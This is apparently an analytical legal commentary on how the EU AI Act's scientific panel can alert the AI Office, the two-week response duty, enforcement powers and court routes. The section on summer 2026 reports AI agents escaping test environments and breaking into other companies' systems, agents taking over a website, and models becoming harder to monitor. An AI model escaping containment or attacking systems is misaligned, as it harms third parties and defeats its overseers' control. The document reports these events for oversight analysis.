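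It is less certain which models the risk ground covers. For example, a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold, might be unusually good at helping people make a dangerous pathogen, even though the Commission has not designated it as a model with systemic risk. Both the wording of the risk ground and Recital 163 would allow an alert, because they refer to general-purpose models without any further condition.

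The broader reading is more convincing, although there is also an argument for a narrower one. The title of Article 90 and the description of alerts in Article 68 both refer to "systemic risks". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a smaller model may not have. But a title and a requirement for contact details should not override the grounds themselves.

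The inconsistency could still limit what the AI Office does next, because its power to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks applies only to models with systemic risk. The AI Office could ask the developer of the smaller model in this example for information and check whether it was meeting its existing obligations, but it could not use the evaluation power unless the model belonged in that class. The panel can reduce this problem by using both grounds in the same alert, arguing that the model poses a concrete risk and that its capabilities justify classifying it as a model with systemic risk. Unreleased models raise a separate difficulty, because the Act generally exempts development and testing before a model reaches the market.

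### Whether the public can see an alert

The implementing regulation lists the panel's opinions and recommendations among what the secretariat must publish, but not its alerts. The artificialintelligenceact.eu overview also doesn't mention alerts among the things the panel shares publicly, which include opinions, recommendations and hearing records.

An alert arguably counts as an opinion or recommendation. The duty to publish applies to those the panel gives as part of its Article 68(3) tasks, which include alerting the AI Office. The omission could also be an oversight, since the same list cites the wrong paragraph for hearings. But the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter and requires a secure interface for sending them, which suggests that its drafters did not expect immediate publication. Even if the duty applies, the secretariat can withhold trade secrets and similar material.

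Keeping the full text of an alert private at first makes sense, because it might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, and publishing it could harm a developer over a suspicion the AI Office has not yet examined. But if alerts stay secret permanently, outsiders cannot check whether the AI Office processed them on time or had good reasons for closing them. The AI Office also helps run the secretariat, so it has a say in whether the public learns about an alert addressed to it. A sensible compromise would be to publish a short notice once the AI Office has made its decision, then an edited version of the alert when it is safe to release.

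Without a clear rule, it is hard for now to tell how often the panel uses this power. The Commission's page on the panel and its report on the November 2026 meeting mention no alerts, but the panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

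## What must the AI Office do with an alert, and who has the final say?

The AI Office must evaluate each qualified alert and decide within two weeks whether to act on it, but it does not have to act. If it does, the Commission has the final say over what happens to the model. The developer can ask the EU courts to review the outcome, but the panel probably cannot.

### The two-week response duty

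Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the Act itself does not oblige it to respond. The response duty comes from Article 19 of the European Commission's 2025 implementing regulation on the panel. The AI Office has to:

1. evaluate the alert, asking for more information if it needs it;
2. decide whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which range from a request for information to the withdrawal of a model;
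3. inform the AI Board before launching a measure, or close the alert if it decides not to launch one.

The two-week deadline covers only this decision. The AI Office does not have to finish an investigation by then, and a single request for information to the developer would be enough to avoid closing the alert. The regulation sets no deadline for the work that follows. It also sets no consequence for missing the two-week deadline, so an alert still undecided after two weeks neither lapses nor automatically triggers a measure.

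This duty has a weaker legal footing than the duties in the Act itself. The Commission could amend the panel's regulation with the approval of member-state representatives, without a vote in the European Parliament or the panel's agreement. The Commission therefore has a large say over its own deadline for answering alerts.

Two weeks is a short time to judge a technical claim that a majority of the panel has supported. The evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size would struggle to repeat the panel's tests in time. A serious alert will probably lead first to a request for information, which commits the Commission to little and lets it keep looking into the problem.

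### How a late question extends the deadline

The AI Office's two weeks to decide run only from the day it receives a complete alert, so it can extend the deadline by asking for more information at any time before its decision. If it asks a question on day 13, for example, the two weeks run from the day it receives the answer that completes the alert.

| Date | What happens | When the two weeks end |
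|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January | The AI Office receives the alert | Tuesday 26 January |
| Monday 25 January (day 13) | The AI Office asks for more information | No date until the panel answers |
| Thursday 4 February | The panel answers | Thursday 18 February |

The AI Office now has 37 days from when it first receives the alert, instead of 14. The panel's answer takes up 10 of the extra 23 days, and restarting the clock adds the other 13.

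This example assumes that the two-week period restarts, which is the better reading because the regulation gives the AI Office two weeks from receipt of the complete alert. One could argue instead that the period only pauses, in which case the AI Office would have to decide by Friday 5 February.

The time limits in the table start the day after receipt, as they normally do in EU law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating models and fining their developers, starts its time limits on the next working day. It applies this rule to time limits in the Act and in the regulation itself, but doesn't mention the panel's regulation. The two ways of counting would give different dates only if an alert or an answer arrived just before a weekend or a holiday.

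A bigger weakness is that the AI Office can ask as many questions as it likes. It could ask another on 17 February, day 13 of the new period, and postpone its decision again. A second question may be justified, especially if the first answer reveals something unexpected. But a limit of one request, made within the first week, would have given the AI Office a fair chance to fill gaps and made the deadline harder to extend.

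The regulation is also unclear about who should answer. It refers to "the requesting member of the scientific panel", a phrase that also appears in its rules on requests for developers' documents. The phrase makes sense when a rapporteur asks for documents, but a majority of the panel issues an alert, so there is no obvious requesting member. If the answer needed another vote, the delay could be much longer. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this problem by letting each alert name a member who can answer questions about it.

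An incomplete alert delays the AI Office's duty to decide, but the Commission can still act. For example, if the incomplete alert describes an urgent danger, the Commission can send the developer a request for information on its own initiative while it waits for the panel's answer.

### Closing an alert without giving reasons

Article 19 does not require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert. This is odd, because the AI Office must explain several comparable refusals. The last refusal in the table below comes from the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026.

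| What the AI Office decides | Who must receive its reasons | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| To close a qualified alert | Nobody | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Not to seek a developer's documents for the panel | The panel | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Not to let a national authority use the panel's help | The national authority | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Not to act on a national authority's suspicion about an AI system under the AI Office's supervision | The authority's national contact point | Four months |

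A rapporteur backed by a third of the panel therefore has a clearer right to an explanation than a majority of the panel does. The AI Office also doesn't have to report closed alerts to the AI Board, though it must report requests for documents, so member states may never learn that the panel raised a concern. The panel should at least find out that an alert has been closed, because the secure interface for sending alerts must include a function for closing them.

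General EU law may require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although this is an inference and not a settled rule. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Both rank above the implementing regulation, so an omission there cannot override them. Article 19 also describes the AI Office as taking "a decision", which supports applying these requirements when it closes an alert.

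However, the duty to give reasons mainly protects people whose legal position a decision affects, and helps judges review the decision. Closing an alert takes no rights away from the panel and imposes nothing on the developer, so it may not be a legal act. The Commission could also argue that the panel is part of its advisory structure, which would make a closure an internal matter. And since the drafters required reasons elsewhere in the regulation, they may have left that requirement out here on purpose.

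The argument for a short statement of reasons still seems stronger. The regulation gives the panel a right to a decision on its alert, but that right is worth much less if members cannot tell whether the AI Office found their evidence weak, disagreed about the risk or had other priorities. Reasons would also help the panel decide whether to issue a second alert about the same model, which nothing prevents it from doing. The AI Office has to evaluate the alert anyway, so writing down its conclusion would take little extra work. But no court has ruled on this, and an explicit duty in Article 19 would be safer than relying on general principles.

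### Requests for information and evaluations

If the AI Office decides to act, the Commission's mildest formal power is a request for information under Article 91. It can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. An alert may slightly widen what the Commission can ask about, because Article 90 lets it use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter". It could reasonably ask about a danger even before it suspects a particular breach.

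A structured dialogue with the developer probably does not count as launching a measure, because the Act treats it as a step that comes before one. If the AI Office wanted only to talk to the developer, it would have to close the alert, although it could keep talking afterwards.

The Commission can go further and test the model under Article 92. In the Act's amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the AI Office must consult the AI Board first, and it can evaluate a model in two situations:

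- It wants to check compliance, and the information from the developer is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate EU-wide systemic risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert on the risk ground.

Only the first situation requires the Commission to seek information beforehand. The AI Office could therefore move straight to testing after an alert about a dangerous model that already counts as having systemic risk.

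The July 2026 procedural regulation sets out this power in much more detail. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the evaluation justifies it, the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, which can include the model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal how officials are testing the model, so that the developer can't watch the tests and prepare for them.

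The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation without the open call it normally uses to find other experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources. These rules suit people who run evaluation companies better than the panel's general rules do, because they cover links between organisations as well as personal contracts.

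Developers have some protection in an evaluation. The Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons when it asks for access, and the access must suit the evaluation's objectives. A developer can also object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard makes it hard for a developer to remove a critical expert on weak evidence.

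### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest power over a model. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that a developer:

- comply with the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
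- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it requests mitigation, but the text does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, the more severe measure. However, EU law's general principle of proportionality would make it hard to defend a withdrawal without strong evidence, or where a milder measure would have worked. An evaluation is the most obvious source of that evidence, so the difference will probably matter only in an emergency.

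In an emergency, the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, or another public-interest ground that the Act covers. The Commission must also find *prima facie* (at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act. An alert showing that a model is dangerous would not be enough by itself. But developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate such risks, so evidence of a severe danger will often also suggest a breach.

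This interim power could face a legal challenge. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so interim measures only let it use that power sooner. This answer is plausible, but the courts would have to settle the question.

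Article 94 also gives developers general procedural rights, taken from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The panel, by contrast, has no express right to reasons when the AI Office closes an alert.

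The developer of a model with systemic risk can avoid a requested measure by proposing its own mitigation measures during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This can be quicker than a dispute over evidence, and the developer may know best how to fix its model. But the Commission might accept too little in order to finish the case. The procedural regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or the systemic risk changes significantly.

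### Designating a model as posing systemic risk

An alert on the classification ground may instead call for designating the model as one with systemic risk under Article 52. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

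Article 19 does not mention designation under Article 52. If the AI Office agreed with an alert and the Commission was ready to designate the model without further investigation, the AI Office would have to close the alert because it had launched none of the measures in Articles 91 to 93. An alert can therefore succeed and still be closed, so the number of closures would be a poor measure of how seriously the AI Office takes the panel.

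The cross-references in Article 52 are also odd. The article provides for designation after an alert on the risk ground, although the classification ground seems meant for that purpose. This should cause little trouble, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and Article 51 refers to alerts without limiting them to one ground.

Designation is one of the few responses that the public should be able to see. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. But a new entry would not show whether the panel had issued an alert, because the Commission might have been notified by the developer.

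### Fines and the developer's right to reply

The Commission can later fine a developer for breaking the Act or for failing to cooperate after an alert. Refusing access for an evaluation can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before imposing a fine. The procedural regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.

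The developer can ask to see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential passages removed, and a few of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions. But this right does not cover the scientific panel's internal documents or correspondence. An alert probably falls within that exception, so a developer might have to defend itself without reading the alert that started the case. If the Commission relied on the alert in its findings, the developer would have a much stronger claim to see it.

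The Commission has five years from the developer's conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart the period, but the total usually cannot exceed ten years. An alert does not restart the period because it comes from the panel, not the Commission.

Until August 2027, the Commission's full enforcement powers will not cover models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. An alert about one of these models could still lead the AI Office to examine the problem, but a formal measure might have to wait.

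The digital omnibus left Articles 90 to 94 and Article 101 unchanged, but it gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalty payments. The Commission has drafted separate procedural rules for such cases, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft's safeguards for access to the file. An alert about a model could draw attention to a chatbot that uses it, but under Article 19, inspecting the chatbot's maker does not count as a response to the alert.

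All of these powers are discretionary. In November 2026 Uuk reported that three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, had urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the Commission's recent information requests with every step up to market removal and fines if needed. The panel can make a similar argument in an alert, but it cannot compel the Commission to take the next step.

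### The panel's role once the Commission acts

When the AI Office decides to launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93, the panel's secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on adopting it. The secretariat must consult the panel's chair about the choice, but it does not have to pick members who supported the alert. The Commission does not have to follow the appointees' advice.

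This role could still give the panel useful influence. The three members can explain which tests matter, suggest what to ask the developer and point out weaknesses in a proposed commitment. The appointment also gives the panel the rapporteur it needs to request a developer's documents. Advising on a measure probably qualifies as a task for which the panel can make such a request, because the Act gives it a general task of supporting enforcement, but this is a matter of interpretation.

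The panel has no formal role in deciding when to close a case. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint from a company that builds products on someone else's model, it must let that company express its views before closing them. The procedural regulation gives the panel no equivalent right, even if the panel's alert led to the case. The panel could still offer its opinion, but the Commission could close the proceedings without waiting for it.

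### What a developer can challenge in court

A developer has a settled right under Article 263 TFEU to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision addressed to it. It must normally do so within two months, and it can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Bringing a case does not automatically suspend the decision, so a developer that wants to keep selling a model it has been ordered to withdraw would have to ask the court for a temporary suspension.

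The courts have more power over fines than over other measures. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that challenges one risks a larger fine. They can annul an unlawful Commission decision on a withdrawal or a designation, but they cannot replace it with their own. After an annulment, the Commission would have to decide again in line with the judgment.

How early a developer can sue is less certain. It probably cannot challenge the alert itself, because an alert does not change the developer's legal position. The answer is less clear for a request for information, but the courts would probably review one because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. They already review formal demands for information in competition cases.

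Once the Commission has adopted a measure, the developer could challenge it partly by citing defects in the alert, such as a decisive vote cast by a panel member with a conflict of interest. That might not be enough to win, because the Commission can use most of its powers without an alert. The measure would be harder to overturn if the AI Office had checked the panel's evidence and reached its own conclusion.

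### What anyone can do about a closed alert

People who think the AI Office was wrong to close an alert have much weaker options than a developer does. The Treaties specify who can use each procedure, but how they apply to alerts is partly inferred.

| Who | Possible route | Main difficulty | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | Action for annulment | No provision gives the panel legal personality | Strong inference |
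| Panel members, civil society groups and rival companies | Action for annulment | They must show that the closure concerns them directly and individually | The test is settled, and failing it is very likely |
| A member state | Action for annulment | A closure may not be an act that courts can review | The right to sue is settled, but the result is uncertain |
| EU citizens and residents | Complaint to the European Ombudsman | The Ombudsman cannot overturn the closure | Settled |

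Competition case law is unlikely to help the panel or its members challenge the AI Office's decision to close an alert. The courts let a complainant challenge the Commission's rejection of a competition complaint, but complainants have procedural rights of their own, including a right to comment before the rejection. The panel's regulation gives neither the panel nor its members a similar right when the AI Office closes an alert.

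If the AI Office ignored an alert, the way to challenge it would be an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act and then give it two months to respond, more than four times the AI Office's own deadline. Private claimants would again struggle to show that the Commission owed them a decision. A member state would not have that problem, but the AI Office could probably end the dispute by closing the alert, since a refusal counts as a response.

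Without going to court, a member state's market surveillance authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model. Article 88 of the Act allows this if it is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own work. An authority that knew about a closed alert could raise the same danger this way, but the Commission would still decide what to do.

The European Ombudsman is probably the most practical route for individuals. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration, which could include a missed deadline, repeated questions with no clear purpose or a refusal to explain a closure. Complainants do not have to show that the problem affected them personally, so a panel member who is an EU citizen or lives in the EU could complain. They would have to contact the Commission first and respect their confidentiality duties. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's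 documents and recommend that it reconsider. The Commission can refuse, but it would have to defend its refusal in public.

EU citizens and residents can also request the alert and the record of its closure under the EU's rules on public access to documents. The Commission could withhold them to protect an investigation or a developer's commercial interests. But the person who asked could challenge the Commission's final refusal in court, because it would be a decision addressed to them, even though they could not challenge the closure itself.

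## How has the scientific panel been used since June 2026?

In its first six months, the scientific panel has mainly helped the AI Office with an inquiry that the Office had already begun after AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Panel members discussed the incidents with the Commission in October and contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert.

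The incidents also exposed a disagreement about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The answer affects how early the panel can use its escalation power.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June, two months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The first serious incident came to light in late July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Stan called this the first documented case of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaping from a test and attacking another company's live systems.

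OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check the records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real companies three times, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week. Human error led to these breaches. Most coverage implies that they were less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) states only that the two cases differed in seriousness.

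Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. Reuters quotes an official who said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission gained that power on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's announcement.

In another case, researchers revealed in September that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the Commission had received an incident report and was "looking into" the matter.

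By October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, had told the panel about loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes her speech. One panel member co-founded an organisation that evaluates models, which makes the mention of evaluators awkward for the panel.

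### Three sets of requests for information

News reports give dates from late August to November for the Commission's requests to AI companies, mostly because there were three separate sets of requests.

| Subject | When the Commission sent them | Who received them | Panel's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use | Week of 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | None |
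| Copyright and training data | Week of 24 August | More than 30 companies | None |
| Loss-of-control incidents | Between 9 October and 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Contributed questions |

The 24 August date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

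Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the safety and copyright requests separately. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

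Other outlets combined the two sets of requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gave a single figure of more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv used the same figure for the copyright requests alone, so the number that had to answer questions about safety may be much smaller. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) gave the later date of 1 September, which is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

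The Commission did not name any recipients at first. Virkkunen identified OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview that the German news agency dpa reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. This probably referred to the August requests rather than a new round, because in a speech in Dublin that day Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the August topics. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' explanation that the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents both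 companies had volunteered were insufficient.

The third set was new. In November, Uuk summarised a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. The Commission later confirmed that it had asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It said the panel had contributed questions since 9 October.

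Punto Informatico had already reported on 15 October that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. But it listed the August topics, so it probably confused the two rounds.

### The panel's meetings in October and November

Virkkunen convened the special meeting of 9 October. According to the European Commission, its subjects were loss of control, the "monitorability" of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing), and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

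Members raised concerns about two trends that went beyond the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The first was that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices remained inadequate, which meant many incidents might go unreported. The second was that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended.

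At least one subject of the meeting came up again in the Commission's later questions. According to Uuk's summary of Rapporteur's account, the Commission asked for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel may have suggested this question, but Virkkunen had put monitorability on the agenda herself, so it could equally have come from the AI Office.

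The panel met again on 23 November, for its second regular meeting and its first in person. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work in the morning. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of the panel's initial work on:

- methods for evaluating models;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

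These topics match the kinds of danger an alert might cover, but the members were still deciding what to do about them almost six months after their appointment, perhaps partly because they all have other jobs.

The panel's chair and vice-chair also discussed cooperation with the EU's other AI advisory bodies that month. They met the Advisory Forum on 16 November and the AI Board on 18 November, at the meeting announced in the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The contact with the AI Board could be useful if the AI Office ever has to inform the Board about an alert.

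### Has the panel issued a qualified alert?

The scientific panel has probably not issued an alert since June 2026. The Commission's web pages mention none, and its report on the meeting of 23 November describes the panel's contribution to the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiry as questions for the AI Office. An alert about either company would have been a much bigger step, so the report would probably have mentioned it.

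The concerns members raised on 9 October were about leading developers and capable models in general, not a particular model, so they do not amount to an alert either.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the panel could issue an alert without the public knowing. But if it did, none of the press coverage of the incidents mentioned it.

By October the panel had little reason to issue an alert about the summer's incidents, because the AI Office was already acting. An alert in early August might have made slightly more difference. If the panel had sent a complete alert on Monday 3 August, the day after the enforcement powers began, the AI Office would have had until 17 August to decide. It sent its first requests a week after that deadline. To gain that week, at least 31 members of a new panel would have had to agree on a reasoned case within days of the two companies' announcements.

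### What invited advice does and does not show

The panel's first known influence therefore came through advice the Commission had invited. This had some advantages over an alert, because members did not need a majority and could help shape the questions before the companies answered them. The third set of requests also asked for every breach of containment, whereas the first had asked for a general account of security practices. If the panel was responsible for that change, it improved the inquiry considerably.

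However, the Commission controlled the subject and timing. It held the special meeting about 11 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and more than six weeks after the first requests went out. It had no duty to respond to the panel. Outsiders cannot tell which questions came from members or whether the AI Office rejected any.

The episode is also little evidence of how the AI Office would treat an unwelcome warning, because the attack on Hugging Face was international news and the Commission was under public pressure to respond. Nothing made public since June shows the panel pressing a concern that the AI Office would have preferred to leave alone.

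Panel members who work closely with the AI Office may be able to settle most concerns quickly by phone, without a formal alert. They may also become reluctant to force a formal decision on officials they work with every month. The Commission's November report describes the panel's future work as taking place "in close cooperation with the AI Office", which is consistent with both possibilities.

### Does the AI Act cover models that are still being tested?

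The main legal objection to the Commission's inquiry is that the incidents happened during testing. Under Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu text), the Act should not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(8) makes this a binding exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

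Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny reports that he thinks the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that treating an escape as putting the agent into service would be a stretch.

The Act's definitions support him. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the definition of "putting into service", which requires someone to supply an AI system for its intended purpose. Nobody supplied the OpenAI agent to Hugging Face, and breaking into the company was not its intended purpose. For a general-purpose model, as opposed to a system built on one, the Act's scope depends on placing the model on the market, which is even less likely to happen by accident.

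The Commission takes a broader view. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Virkkunen has also said existing legislation can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

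Part of this position can reasonably be argued, because the exemption exists to protect research and innovation, and an attack on another company's systems is hardly research. But even if the exemption stops applying when a model escapes, the Commission still has to show that the developer placed the model on the market, and a model can affect a market without being placed on it. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it uses that phrase for planned tests of a system's intended purpose, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

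In September, the Commission gave MLex (2026) a second argument. It suggested that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might itself count as placing the model on the market. Recital 97 of the Act offers some support. It excludes a developer's own model from the rules when the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some other internal uses could be covered.

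Almost every commercial test is essential to a future product. If that were enough to count as placing a model on the market, the testing exemption would cover very little. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of public answers about the Act, which states that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release.

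The Commission has a stronger argument for models that do reach the market. Pistillo points out that whether the Act covers a model used only inside a company is a separate question from what the developer of a covered model must do before release. Under the Code of Practice, a set of commitments signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers the model's entire life, including development before release. Once a model was on sale, the Commission could therefore ask how its developer had controlled it during testing, without arguing that the escape itself was a release.

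This would also explain why the requests for information are easier to defend legally than a fine would be. Both companies already sell advanced models in the EU, and questions about their security and risk assessments are relevant to those models regardless of the status of the ones that escaped. Euronews reported that the incidents took place before the models were on the EU market, but one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already available in the EU at the time of the attack, the exemption would give OpenAI little protection for that model.

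Scannell seems right that an escape from a test does not by itself bring a model under the Act, and the Commission seems right that it can investigate how developers of released models run their tests. That leaves a gap for models that escape but never go on sale because the developer abandons them or keeps them for its own use.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has asked the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption prevents it from dealing with models that break out of their tests. Amending the Act would be cleaner than stretching the definition of the market, but much slower.

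### What this means for an alert about an unreleased model

The outcome of the dispute over testing also determines how early the panel can issue an alert. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and lets its staff use it from April. The model escapes from a test in June and disrupts companies in several EU countries. The developer releases it in September.

| Interpretation | When the panel could first issue an alert |
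|---|---|
| The Act applies only after release (Scannell) | September |
| The Act also applies after an escape that affects the EU market (Commission official) | June |
| The Act can also apply to internal use (Pistillo) | April, if the use has a sufficient link to the EU |

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, treats the question as open but thinks the Act's provisions fit together best under the third interpretation. Under that interpretation, testing before any internal use would remain exempt, as would models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Internal use can begin long before release. He notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

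The Commission official's interpretation would allow alerts sooner than Scannell's, but only after the damage had begun, which is odd for a power meant to warn of risks in advance. In the example, panel members who learned in May that the test environment was insecure could not issue an alert about the model until it had escaped.

The panel could still give an ordinary opinion about the testing of unreleased models. If the developer already had a similar model on the market, the panel could issue an alert about that model and cite the unreleased model's test failures as evidence that the marketed model's safeguards were inadequate. This would work best if the two models had similar capabilities and the developer used the same procedures for both.

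On any of these interpretations, the panel's members could not test a model that nobody outside the company can use, so they would have to rely on published incident reports, leaks or documents that the AI Office agreed to request. The AI Office could also take the narrow view and close the alert on the ground that the Act does not cover the model.

### Staff and the pace of enforcement

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, as reported in June in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's count of 36 in late July is slightly lower, perhaps because it covers a different date or leaves out some posts. By either count, the unit, which would evaluate the panel's alerts,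 has fewer staff than the panel has members.

To get more help, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Appointing outside evaluators would also relieve the staff shortage, if conflicts of interest do not prevent it.

Critics argue that the Commission is moving too slowly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an interview with Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Voss said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such rapid change and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The newsletter also covers a New York Times investigation, which found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered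 enforcement and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

In their open letter of November, the civil society groups went further and called for every step up to market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. The letter also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a developer used or how its model performed in tests.

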